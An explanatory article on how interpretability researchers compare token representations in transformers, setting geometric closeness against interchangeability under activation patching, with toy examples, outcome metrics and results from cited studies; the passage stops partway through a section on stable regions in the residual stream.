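# Intervention-based similarity of token representations: when two internal states can be swapped, and when they also lie close together

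## Token representations and the distances used to compare them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and changes them step by step until it can predict the next word. Researchers who study these models often need to know whether two vectors inside a model are alike. They can measure how close together the vectors lie, or they can replace one with the other while the model runs and see whether the prediction changes. The second method measures intervention-based similarity, and its results do not always match those of the first.

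*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) includes the sentences "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money" in its materials. The word "bank" comes third in both, and the model starts from the same vector for it each time. A few layers later, the two vectors differ because one "bank" follows "steep" and the other follows "local". They could still be similar in direction, in the predictions they lead to, or both, but neither kind of similarity guarantees the other.

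### From text to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token in the vocabulary has its own starting vector, called an embedding. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B, two of the models in the "bank" study, have 12 and 28 layers respectively. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a token representation, or state.

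Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole computation in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each position, to which every block adds its output. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, one layer does this to a state h:

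new h = h + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. At "bank", attention forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from that position and the positions before it, and adds the sum to the stream. This is how "steep" affects the state at "bank".

In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and earlier ones, because attention doesn't extend to later tokens. Scott and colleagues also mention the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A human reader sees two senses of "bank", but a left-to-right model receives the same five tokens up to and including that word. Its state there is therefore identical in both sentences at every layer, and a swap would replace a vector with itself. The sentences that Scott and colleagues used to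 measure distances include similar cases, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The distance at "pen" must be zero, so such pairs can only lower the study's average distances. The "steep" and "local" sentences avoid this problem because the word that indicates the intended sense comes before the ambiguous word.

Some recent designs keep several streams for each position. *Motif 3* (2026), for instance, describes a model with four. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, and the definitions below also assume one.

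Most current models normalise a copy of a state before passing it to a block. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from every entry, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, a block receives practically the same input from a state and from that state made five times longer. Length still matters because the stream keeps the original vector, and adding a block's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so the two runs can drift apart in later layers. Some models normalise at a different point. *LayerRoPE* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 normalises a block's output before adding it to the stream.

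After the last layer comes one more normalisation, and then the prediction. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The unembedding matrix W turns the final state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities for all tokens form the next-token distribution, p.

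The state at "bank" can thus affect the predicted distribution over the token that follows "bank". If any layers remain after that state, it can also affect predictions at later positions through attention.

### Measuring the distance between states, and between predictions

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the differences are 0.2 and −0.6, so the distance is √(0.04 + 0.36), or about 0.63.

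Cosine similarity compares directions. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine and runs from 0 to 2. The two vectors above both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8.

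Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, uses these same vectors to show that the cosine ignores length. Making the second vector five times longer, (4, 3), leaves the cosine at 0.8 but raises the Euclidean distance from 0.63 to 4.24. If all the vectors have length 1, the two measures always agree about which pair is closer, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b). States in a residual stream generally differ in length, so the choice of measure can change the ranking.

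Adding the same vector to both states has the reverse effect. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to each raises the cosine to 0.995 but leaves the distance between them at 1.41. A large component that all states share can therefore give unrelated states a high cosine, which is one reason cosine can mislead in transformers.

Cosine and Euclidean distance both depend only on the two vectors being compared, so we can compute them without running the rest of the model. Neither accounts for how later layers use the vectors. A difference of 0.1 counts the same whether later layers ignore it or multiply it a hundredfold.

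To compare what comes out of the model, researchers usually turn to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose the vocabulary had only the tokens "of", "was" and "account", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 after "The steep bank", but 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after "The local bank". The divergence of the first distribution (P) from the second (Q) is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.25 + 0.1 ln 0.5, or about 0.35 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). In the other direction it is 0.42, so the order matters and careful researchers state it. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same. It becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows, and Scott and colleagues added a tiny constant to prevent this.

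For the swapping experiment in their study, they kept a pair of sentences only if the KL divergence between the model's two predictions was above 1.0 and the lists of most likely next tokens overlapped by less than 40 per cent. The "steep" and "local" pair met both criteria for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B, but not for the much larger Qwen2.5-32B.

A cosine distance is harder to interpret without a baseline. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance between the two states of an ambiguous word was 0.55. Scott and colleagues measured 0.22 for words that keep their meaning but change places, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The two states of an ambiguous word were therefore far apart relative to this baseline. Against a different one, such as randomly chosen pairs of tokens, 0.55 might look small.

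### Close, interchangeable, both or neither

Two states are geometrically similar when they are close under a fixed measure, such as cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. They are interchangeable, at a given layer and position and over a given set of contexts, when swapping them in both directions changes the model's output by less than a stated tolerance. Swapping means copying the state recorded on one input into the model's run on another.

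Both notions come in degrees, so a researcher has to choose how close two states must be to count as "close" and how much change to tolerate when they are swapped. These choices leave four possible outcomes, all of which can occur in a toy model. In this model, a state has two coordinates. The later layers ignore the first coordinate and multiply the second by 100 to get the score for "of", while the score for "account" is fixed at 0. The state (1, 0) therefore gives each token a probability of 0.50. The table shows what happens when another state replaces it.

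| Outcome | Replacement for (1, 0) | Euclidean distance | Cosine | New probability of "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and interchangeable | (1.05, 0) | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| Far and interchangeable | (−1, 0) | 2.00 | −1.000 | 0.50 |
| Close and not interchangeable | (1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Far and not interchangeable | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The states (1.05, 0) and (1, 0.05) are equally far from the original state, and their cosine similarities to it are nearly equal. Yet the first has no effect, while the second makes the model nearly certain. The state pointing in exactly the opposite direction from the original also has no effect.

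*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls the two notions representational similarity, which compares the vectors in the inner layers, and functional similarity, which compares the outputs. It considers two networks that receive the same inputs, whereas the "bank" example has one network and two inputs. We can apply the distinction here by splitting the network at some layer, as *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) does, and calling everything before the split the representation map and everything after it the task map. Geometric similarity then concerns only the vectors that the representation map produces, while interchangeability depends on what the task map does with them. In a transformer, the task map also takes in the states at the other positions, so two states can be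 interchangeable in one sentence and not in the next, which is why the definition includes a set of contexts.

Identical states are always interchangeable, because the task map is a fixed function. So if a swap changes the output, the states must have differed, though the toy model shows that the difference may be tiny.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They define two representations as representationally similar when both contain exactly the same information about the input. Rotating every vector in a layer preserves this information, so the original and rotated versions count as perfectly similar. Later layers trained on the original vectors could still fail completely on the rotated ones. The theorem is sound, but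 it does not justify inferring from a high cosine similarity that two states can be swapped cleanly.

Geometric closeness carries no such guarantee in either direction. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the hidden vector. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden vectors but not the output. In one example, they arranged a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without affecting its output. Networks with the same hidden vectors can also compute different functions if their W₂ differs. These results compare networks whose second layers can differ. A swap inside one model is a stricter test because the later layers stay fixed.

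Peng and colleagues found a related mismatch in a trained language model with four residual streams. Some of the streams were very similar according to a standard similarity index. Setting streams 1 and 3 to zero changed the model's predictions. Restoring only stream 3 undid 82 per cent of that change on average, while restoring only stream 1 undid 67 per cent.

Noise in the weights limits the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe. A network that has to keep working when its weights are slightly off must use hidden vectors whose similarities reflect the task. Noise in the inputs does not reduce this freedom, and neither does a demand for good generalisation.

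## Similarity defined by swapping

To find out whether one state can stand in for another, a researcher has to run the model with the first in place of the second. Researchers call this activation patching, causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names. Some use the names for slightly different set-ups, but the steps are much the same.

### How a swap works

For example, the recipient might be "The steep bank" and the source "The local bank". The swapped state is the one at "bank" after the sixth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

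1. Run the model on the source and store that state.
2. Run the model on the recipient and record its prediction.
3. Run the model on the recipient again, pause after the sixth layer, and overwrite the state at "bank" with the stored one.
4. Let the other six layers run as usual.
5. Compare the new prediction with the recipient's original one and, where it helps, with the source's.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes a browser tool that shows each prompt as a grid, with a row for every token and a column for every layer. The user performs a swap with a single drag from one grid onto another.

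The swap leaves most of the recipient's run unchanged. The states at "The" and "steep" stay the same at every layer, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. From the seventh layer on, the model recomputes the state at "bank" and, in a longer prompt, the states at all later positions. The word "steep" is still in the prompt, so the remaining layers can use it.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes a run of this kind as M(P | Φ), where P is the prompt and Φ lists the places to overwrite and the values to put there. For a single place, a shorter notation will do. Let h(x) be the state at the chosen layer and position on input x, and let F(x, v) be the next-token distribution when the model runs on x with the vector v in that place. For a recipient r and a source s:

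ordinary output = F(r, h(r))

output after the swap = F(r, h(s))

The top line also tests the code, since putting a state back into its own run must change nothing. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) reports that every such self-swap reproduced the original answer margin exactly in a model that handles both images and text.

The source and the recipient usually need to line up token by token. Scott and colleagues required the ambiguous word to be at the same position in both sentences. This requirement and their thresholds on the predictions left 66 of 190 candidate pairs of homonym sentences usable for GPT-2 Small.

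The method draws on two earlier ones. One is causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and gender bias as the effect. The other is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) to test whether a network had learned a particular algorithm. Mediation analysis tests for any effect on the output, whereas an interchange intervention compares the output with an algorithm's prediction, and much of the confusion over what swaps show comes from mixing up these two aims.

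### What "interchangeable" means exactly

Let a be the state that the model produces on input x, and b the state that it produces on input y. The two are interchangeable when

D(F(c, a), F(c, b)) ≤ ε for every context c in C

Here D measures the difference between two output distributions, ε is the tolerance, which can be zero because the definition uses ≤ rather than <, and C is a set of contexts that includes x and y. Anyone who calls two states interchangeable should therefore specify the site, the contexts, the outcome measure, the tolerance, and whether the swap worked in both directions.

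The site is a layer and a position, but the same layer number can refer to different states in different papers. *Attribution Patching* replaces the residual stream as it enters a layer, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it as it leaves. "Layer 5" therefore refers to states one layer apart in the two papers. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) also uses the outgoing vector, on the grounds that it captures the combined effect of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

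Whether two states count as interchangeable can depend on which prompts are tested. Suppose a researcher swaps the states at the end of "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Louvre". We would expect the model to answer "Paris" both times in prompts about the city, but the swap should change its answer in prompts about the year of construction. The states could therefore be interchangeable over a set of prompts about the city, but not over a set that also includes prompts about the year. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn more generally in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patching result holds only for the prompts used to obtain it.

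The formula requires every context to pass. Many studies instead report an average, which one bad context in a hundred barely changes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define approximate agreement between an algorithm and a network but leave open whether to use the average or the worst case. They note that an earlier definition used the worst case.

Requiring C to include both x and y means that the swap is tested in both directions. In context x, F(x, a) is the ordinary output and F(x, b) is the output after a swap. In context y, F(y, b) is the ordinary output and F(y, a) is the output after a swap. One of these swaps can change the output when the other does not, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why. To adapt their example, suppose the later layers detect a feature in two places, the swapped site and one other position. Input x has the feature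 in both places and y has it in neither.

| Rule in the later layers | Output on x | Output on y | x with y's state | y with x's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in either place is enough | on | off | on (unchanged) | on (changed) |
| Both places must have the feature | on | off | off (changed) | off (unchanged) |

A researcher who only put y's state into x would find the two states equivalent under the "either" rule, but the reverse swap would show that they are not. In the patching literature, noising puts a state from a corrupted prompt into a run that gives the right answer, to test whether the original state was necessary. Denoising puts a state from the correct run into the corrupted one, to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

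With a positive tolerance, two states can each be swappable with a third but not with each other. In the toy model, the score for "of" is 100 times a state's second coordinate, and the score for "account" is always 0. The states (1, 0), (1, 0.0041) and (1, 0.0085) therefore give "of" probabilities of about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Let D be the larger of the KL divergences in the two orders, and set the tolerance at 0.05 nats. D is about 0.02 between the first and second states and between the second and third, which is within the tolerance, but about 0.09 between the first and third, which exceeds it.

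| Pair of probabilities for "of" | KL divergence, larger order | Within 0.05 nats? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | about 0.02 | yes |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | about 0.02 | yes |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | about 0.09 | no |

The middle state matches both of its neighbours, but the neighbours don't match each other. The relation is therefore not transitive, so it is not an equivalence relation. Researchers can't use it to sort states into groups whose members are all interchangeable, because where a group ends depends on which state it started from. For small changes, KL also grows roughly with the square of the gap, so two equal steps produce about four times the divergence of one.

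Only a tolerance of zero guarantees transitivity, and then only if every pair is tested in the same contexts. Suppose a researcher tests x's state against y's only on x and y, and y's against z's only on y and z. Both pairs could match exactly and x's state could still fail to match z's, because neither test put z's state into x. In practice, two different states seldom give exactly the same output at a site that the later layers use. It is therefore safer to report the size of each effect than group labels.

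### Equivalent states and shared format

Under this definition, swapping interchangeable states leaves the output unchanged. Some researchers use "interchangeable" for a result in which the output changes every time.

Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model is given a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and should answer D. They split the vocabulary of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a mixed control sample. They then took the state at the last position of a prompt from one band, put it into a prompt from another, and measured how often the model answered with the first prompt's D. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In the four larger models it was at least 0.94 for all 20 pairings of different bands,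 and the researchers call the representations "causally interchangeable".

By the definition above, the states are not similar, since each successful swap replaced one answer with another. The experiment supports the claim that they share a format, like two copies of the same form filled in with different names. They hold different content, in this case different tokens to copy, and the later layers can use either.

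Even that conclusion is too broad, because in three of the five models the layer with the highest IIA was the last one (layer 11 in a 12-layer model, for example, counting from 0). With no layers left to run, the state at the final position completely determines the prediction, so swapping in the state from any source would have produced that source's answer. Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b provide better evidence because their IIA peaked with two layers still to run. Their peak IIA across bands was 0.985 and 0.972, almost the same as within a band.

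Even when two states share a format, swapping one for the other need not make the recipient give the source's answer. *Causal Abstraction* describes a small network that takes four shapes and returns True if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The recipient input is two pentagons, then a triangle and a square. The source input is a square and a pentagon, then two triangles. Each has one equal pair and one unequal pair, so the network returns False for both. If the recipient's neurons for the second pair are replaced with the source's, and the rest of the layer is left unchanged, the network has "equal" for both pairs and returns True. Geiger and colleagues define IIA to handle such cases. The target is whatever the proposed algorithm gives after the same exchange, which may differ from the source's answer.

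Swapping has a similar effect in a much larger model that answers questions about pictures. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), swapping the state at one token of the prompt, in any layer up to 15, made the model answer the source's question about the recipient's picture.

The prediction can also fail. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested whether a multimodal model keeps the intermediate result of a two-step calculation in a form that can be transferred between runs. In one pair, the recipient's first step gave 2 and its second step added 3, so its answer without a swap was 5. The source's first step gave 12 and its final answer was 11. If the recipient used the source's 12 in its own second step, it would answer 15. An answer of 5 would mean that the swap hadn't changed the result, and 11 would mean that the model had copied the source's final answer. Across 384 swaps, covering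 16 such pairs at eight layers and three positions, the model never gave the predicted answer, although some outputs did change. Results like these don't support the claim that the states are equivalent or that they share a format.

### Controls for an unchanged output

An unchanged output is evidence of equivalence only if a swap at that site could have changed it, and sometimes no swap could. Suppose the prompt is "The steep bank holds the" and a researcher replaces the state at "bank" after the last layer. No attention block remains to carry information from "bank" to the final position, so the prediction after "the" is the same whichever vector is used. The unchanged prediction is no evidence that the original and replacement vectors are equivalent.

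A swap can also have no effect at a site that matters, because later layers can recover the same information from elsewhere. If the state at "bank" is swapped after the sixth layer, attention in the seventh can draw on "steep" and restore the riverside sense. A state can also be spread over several positions. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patching located a piece of information at one token around layer 20 and at a later token, a colon, from layer 23 to layer 29. Replacing the state at any single token in between never changed the answer. The paper infers that the information travels across several of these tokens together, and its next experiment patched them all at once.

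To guard against both problems, the researcher adds a positive control, a second swap at the same site from a source that should change the output. If "The local bank" and "The new bank" seem interchangeable, a swap from "The steep bank" should still change the prediction. If it doesn't, the earlier result shows only that the site has no influence in these prompts.

Makou and colleagues ran a check of this kind at every layer, using pairs of prompts from the same band with different answers. In all five models, IIA was 0 at layers 0 to 2. In the four larger ones, it then rose from 0.06 or less to 0.73 or more within two to seven layers. They also tried 14 positions at the best layer, and only the last position scored above zero. A null result at the other 13 would not have been evidence of similarity. The check shows sensitivity only to the content it varies, so a site that carries the token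 to copy might carry nothing about, for example, the language of the prompt.

They took the same precaution in another part of the study, where they compared circuits (the sets of connections that a model needs for a task) and concluded that circuits from different frequency bands did the same job. To show that the comparison could have found a difference, they trained ten small transformers on a task in which one cue token determines whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Six of these models learned both rules and demonstrably relied on different components for each, and the comparison detected the difference in all six.

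A positive control uses a source that should matter, but it also helps to know what a typical source does. In "Once upon a", the model may predict "time" from the other words, whatever state is at "upon". If almost any state would leave the prediction unchanged, then the fact that one particular state does so is weak evidence that it is similar to the original. Swapping in states from many unrelated inputs gives a baseline for comparison. A change of 0.02 nats is strong evidence of similarity if unrelated sources typically cause a change of 1.5 nats, but almost no evidence if they typically cause a change of 0.03.

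*StateSwap* (2026) includes a version of this baseline. The method adds a marker token to a multiple-choice question and swaps the state at that token between two framings of the question. In most cases, the response stayed close to the original. Setting the state to zero or replacing it at random made the responses much less similar, so the model did depend on that state. This comparison somewhat favors the method, though, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model produces in normal use and may disrupt the run for that reason alone. A state taken from an unrelated question would have been a harder test.

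### Choosing an outcome measure

Four scores are common. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the swap. The logit difference looks at two tokens only, such as the source's answer and the recipient's, and subtracts one score from the other. Researchers often rescale it:

recovered share = (LD after swap − LD of recipient) / (LD of source − LD of recipient)

The result is 0 if the swap left the difference unchanged and 1 if it moved the recipient all the way to the source's value. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most likely tokens that two predictions have in common. Scott and colleagues set k to 10 and compared the swapped prediction with the source's. They also used a ratio of KL divergences. IIA measures how often the model's answer matches the predicted one.

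These scores can disagree badly. Suppose the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the recipient is "The Colosseum is in", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The predicted answer after a swap is "Paris". The table gives the logits in the two ordinary runs and after three imaginary swaps.

| Run | "Rome" | "Paris" | "the" | "a" | KL from recipient | Recovered share | Top-2 overlap with recipient | Predicted answer? |
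|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Source | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Partial shift to "Paris" | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.38 | 40% | 100% | no |
| Narrow win for "Paris" | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 | 0.84 | 55% | 50% | yes |
| Boost to "the" | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1.50 | 0% | 100% | no |

The boost to "the" is by far the largest effect when measured by KL, but it does not affect the logit difference, because the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" did not change. Top-2 overlap shows no change for either the boost or the partial shift. Under IIA, the partial shift is a failure and the narrow win is a success, although the two differ by only 15 percentage points in recovered share.

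The disagreement also appears in real measurements. *The Elephant in the Question* moved one word's states at every layer from three trained versions of a model into the untrained original. Before the swap, the original answered 41 of 56 questions correctly.

| Trained version | Its own correct answers | Original's correct answers after the swap | Share of the margin gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
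| First | 47 | 47 | 38% |
| Second | 46 | 47 | 39% |
| Third | 51 | 49 | 21% |

The states from the first version carried over all of the gain in correct answers from training, but little more than a third of the gain in the average margin in favour of the right answer. The third version produced the most correct answers after the swap but retained the smallest share of its margin.

Published advice tends to favour the logit difference. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared it with the probability of the correct answer and found that the choice of metric changed their conclusions. When they patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the last token of the subject looked 4.33 times as important as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as important when measured by logit difference.

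In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Nanda also failed to detect an attention head that works against the correct answer when they measured effects by probability. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of more than 0.027. The probability of the correct name was only 0.03 before the patch, so it could fall by at most 0.03, and the head lowered it by 0.022. They did detect the head with the logit difference, which has no lower limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also prefers a logit difference to the probability of a single token.

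Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when the scores conflict. But the logit difference can mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to lower the logit of the recipient's answer, which improves the difference. In the example above, a swap that wrecked the run and made all four tokens equally likely would have a recovered share of 50 per cent. They therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well. They consider counts such as accuracy and top-k overlap too coarse for exploring a model, because these can miss a real contribution that doesn't push a token over a threshold. They object less to using such counts to confirm a finished hypothesis.

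This advice comes from work on localisation, which aims to find the parts of a model that carry a particular piece of information. It also suits tests of shared format, which likewise start from a predicted answer, but it is poorly suited to tests of equivalence. A test of whether a swap leaves the output unchanged has to count the boost to "the" as a failure, and the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" misses that boost. The rescaled version has a further problem because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, a ratio like this is meaningful only when its denominator is positive and not too small. Good candidates for equivalence often come from inputs with nearly the same prediction, which makes the denominator close to zero. KL divergence avoids both problems, and Heimersheim and Nanda themselves recommend it for comparing complete outputs.

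IIA is informative only under two conditions. The source and the recipient must call for different answers, because otherwise a swap at a site with no influence would score perfectly. The model must also be able to do the task without intervention. The smallest Pythia model reached an IIA of only 0.28 in the check within bands, but its ordinary accuracy on the same pairs was 0.27, so the low IIA is not evidence that the model lacks a shared format. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* deals with this by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly without intervention.

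That filter can exclude almost all the prompts. Peng and colleagues found that their model could complete only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. They instead chose KL divergence, which can use every prompt because it doesn't require a correct answer. But a large KL divergence from the recipient's original output doesn't show what the prediction changed to, so the researcher also has to compare the swapped output with the source's.

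## Representations far apart that can be swapped without effect

In the toy model, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, yet swapping them has no effect because the later layers ignore the first coordinate. In trained transformers, distant states can also be swapped without effect, for several reasons. Some follow from the network's arithmetic and hold exactly, while others are only tendencies whose strength depends on the model, the layer and the direction in which the two states differ.

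### Directions that a weight matrix ignores

Ignoring normalisation, a block reads a state by multiplying it by a weight matrix. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It turns a state (x, y, z) into (x + y, z), so (3, 1, 2) and (−7, 11, 2) both become (4, 2). The two states look unrelated, with a distance of 14.1 and a cosine of −0.12, but anything later layers compute from the product alone is the same for both.

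The difference between these states is (−10, 10, 0), which the matrix turns into (0, 0). The null space of a matrix W is the set of all vectors that it turns into zero:

N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}

If a nonzero vector v is in the null space of a matrix W, so that Wv = 0, adding v to a state h does not change the product Wh, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. Every multiple of v is also in the null space, so two states with the same product can be arbitrarily far apart.

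Large null spaces are common. A state in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, and each attention head compresses it to 64 numbers, so the null space of the compressing matrix has at least 704 dimensions. Swapping two states that differ only within this null space can still change the model's output, because other heads and the feed-forward blocks multiply the same state by different matrices, and the residual stream carries the difference to the unembedding matrix.

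In GPT-2, adding the same constant to all 768 entries of a state leaves the input to every later block and to the unembedding matrix unchanged, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. If the constant is 100, the old and new states are 100 × √768, or about 2,771, apart. This invariance doesn't hold in models with RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Two states recorded on real text will hardly ever differ only by a constant, so the exact guarantee seldom helps with an actual swap.

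Directions with almost no effect may be much more common. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a state to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make its replies more formal. Adding a small vector v changes the logits by roughly Jv, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the state. This estimate stays the same if we add to v any vector in the null space of J, so many different steering vectors should have the same effect.

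One test added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Across five traits, such as politeness, the average difference in the trait's score was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. A larger test with 50 random directions per trait gave averages above 0.2 in three of ten cases.

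These experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. The added vectors had length 1, so the effect may have been small only because the vectors were short. A vector at right angles to the steering vector also does not necessarily lie in the null space of J. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of the states, which describes how states vary but not which variations the later layers use.

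### The behavioural null-space

Later layers do more than multiply by one matrix. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, therefore extend the definition to any function ψ, such as all the computation that follows a given layer. For a set of states X, the behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X}

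If the difference between two states belongs to this set, and X contains the state being replaced, the swap cannot change the output. Membership in the set is a stricter condition than interchangeability, because the same difference must have no effect on the output for any state in X.

The function ψ(x) = x² shows that two states can be interchangeable even though adding their difference to another state changes the output. The "states" 3 and −3 both give 9, so adding −6 to 3 leaves the output unchanged. But adding −6 to 1 gives −5, which raises the output from 1 to 25. So −6 belongs to the behavioural null-space when X contains only 3, but not when it also contains 1.

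A change that leaves the output the same may alter it when scaled, which cannot happen with a matrix. For example, if the function squares its input, adding −6 to 3 gives −3 and the output stays at 9, but adding half of −6 gives 0 and the output falls to 0. Two states can therefore be interchangeable even though the states on the straight line between them give different outputs. Some changes also leave the output the same in one prompt but not in another.

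A swap can also change intermediate computations without changing the final output. Grant and colleagues point out that a vector in the behavioural null-space of all the later layers together may still alter what one of those layers computes.

They also describe an idealised case in which part of a state affects the output only through the signs of its entries. They call this part a "behaviorally binary" subspace. If it has one coordinate, values of 0.5 and 40 have the same effect, while −0.5 can have a different one. Distance therefore poorly predicts which values can be swapped, because 0.5 is 39.5 away from 40, which can replace it, and only 1 away from −0.5, which might not be able to.

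In their example, this coordinate rises and falls together with another part of the state. Suppose one input gives the state (10, 8) and another gives (1, 0.5), and the second coordinate affects the output only through its sign. Replacing the 8 in the first state with the 0.5 from the second gives (10, 0.5). The model never produces that combination on ordinary input, but its output is the same as for (10, 8) because 8 and 0.5 are both positive.

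Grant and colleagues constructed this case rather than finding it in a trained language model. Something similar happens in any network with ReLU units, which turn every negative input into 0, so inputs of −1 and −50 to a unit have the same effect on the rest of the network.

### Differences in length

Normalisation can also make states interchangeable when they are far apart. After the last layer, a state's length has practically no effect on the prediction. With RMSNorm, for example, the states (3, 4) and (30, 40) lead to the same probabilities although they are 45 apart. Euclidean distance is therefore misleading here, and cosine similarity is the correct measure because it ignores length.

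In earlier layers, normalisation only partly removes the effect of a difference in length, because the residual stream keeps the original length. Suppose the state is (10, 0) in one run and (50, 0) in another, and the next block adds (0, 5) to both. The new states point about 27 and 6 degrees away from the first axis, so the following block receives different inputs even after normalisation. How much length matters therefore depends on how many layers remain and how much they add.

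### Plateaus and stable regions

Later layers may shrink a difference even when it affects the direction of a state. In 2024, several groups reported activation plateaus, which are areas around a state where moving it has little effect until it reaches the edge, where the effect rises steeply.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed an early state of GPT-2 Small in steps of 0.5 and recorded how far the state after the last layer moved. A typical early state had a length of about 56, and two states from different texts were about 40 apart. When the researchers pushed one real state towards another, the final state changed most steeply after 41 steps on average, or roughly 21 units, about half the typical distance between two states.

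The plateaus were flatter around states from real text than around random points with the same mean and covariance. Giglemiani and colleagues measured movement in the last-layer state rather than in the prediction because, they note, plots of KL divergence tend to obscure the plateaus. Swapping two states within a region that looks flat in the last layer could therefore still change the predicted probabilities by more than a given tolerance.

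Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in newer models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They took the states A and B at the last token of two prompts, just after the first layer, and put mixtures of them into the first prompt's run:

mixture = A + α(B − A)

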